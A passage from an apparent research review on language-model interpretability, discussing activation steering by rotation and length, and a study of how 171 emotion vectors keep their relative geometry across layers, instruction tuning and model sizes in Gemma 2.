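Keeping the length constant also didn't always make steering safer. In one experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation until its cosine with the concept direction was 0.7. Making the rotated activations 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the scores for the intended concept. They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept.

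That explanation is hard to reconcile with normalization, which gives the next block almost the same input regardless of the activation's length. The extra length may instead help because later blocks change a longer activation's direction less, which limits their response to an unusual direction.

The classifier results support using norm-matched tests of plateaus. A rotation changes the part of the activation that carries the concept but keeps the length fixed, so a change in length can't confuse the comparison. But the same rotation moves longer activations farther. A 20-degree rotation moves an activation of length 150 three times as far as one of length 50, and later additions can more easily turn the shorter one back. The width of a plateau could therefore depend on the length of the activation at its centre, particularly in Gemma if lengths vary as much in its early layers. Researchers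 could check this by sorting their anchors by length. The exponents are less exposed to this problem, because they stayed in the same range when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added vectors without fixing the length.

Aparin and Gaintseva also turned steered activations in other directions while keeping their length and their cosine with the concept constant. This generally raised perplexity, least for random directions and most for directions of high variance. The manifold account predicts this order if high-variance directions run along the manifold and random ones lead off it. But the model could also be more sensitive to directions in which activations normally vary, with no manifold involved.

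### The same arrangement in different layers and models

Stability can also mean that activations keep their arrangement relative to one another. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, measured this for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. All six models processed the same 205,200 short stories, 1,200 for each emotion. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all stories, and then removed the directions that accounted for half the variation in activations on emotionally neutral dialogues.

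The cosines between all pairs of emotions give a table of 14,535 numbers for each layer. To measure persistence in the second half of a network, Hollowell sampled seven layers and averaged the correlations between their tables. The average correlation was 0.992 to 0.993 in five models and 0.949 in the base model with 27 billion parameters.

The final layer explains the lower value. Without it, the average rises to 0.994. Six of the 21 pairs of layers include the final one, so its correlation with the other six must average about 0.84. Hollowell extracted the activations again with two different random seeds and found the same divergence, which built up over the last few layers. The instruction-tuned version of the same model diverged much less. Final layers often specialize in producing the output, but that doesn't explain why this model differs from the rest.

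The arrangement also persists across tuning and scale. Hollowell compared models that differ only in tuning or only in size, and the cosine similarity between their tables was 0.992 to 0.996. He then used four fifths of the emotions to fit a rotation and a single change of scale between pairs of models, and predicted where the remaining emotions would lie. Across fifteen pairs, all but one prediction landed nearest the correct emotion. However, variation in the larger models was spread over more directions. The share along the leading direction, which tracks how pleasant an emotion is, fell from about 32% in the smallest base model to 27% in the largest.

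Much of this agreement may come from the words in the stories. The predictions worked equally well on vectors made from the embedding matrices alone, before any layer had run. When the two models were given different story topics, simple word counts identified the correct emotion about 88% of the time. The agreement doesn't require the layers to converge on a shared geometry of emotion if the text already contains most of it.

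None of this measures how a model responds to a perturbation. Each emotion's vector averages over 1,200 stories, which hides what happens to individual activations. If every story's activation has an independent deviation of size 1, the deviations contribute only about 0.03 to the average, so a layer could triple or remove them and the table of cosines would barely change. The cosines also don't depend on overall scale, so a layer could move all the emotions farther apart in the same proportion without affecting the table. Hollowell did no steering and notes that the study can't show whether the models use these vectors when they write.

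Researchers could connect the two properties by moving the activation for a single story along the guilt vector at one layer, then checking at a later layer whether the displacement had shrunk and whether it still pointed along that layer's guilt vector. The two largest Gemma models would be useful to compare because their emotion geometry is nearly the same until the last few layers.
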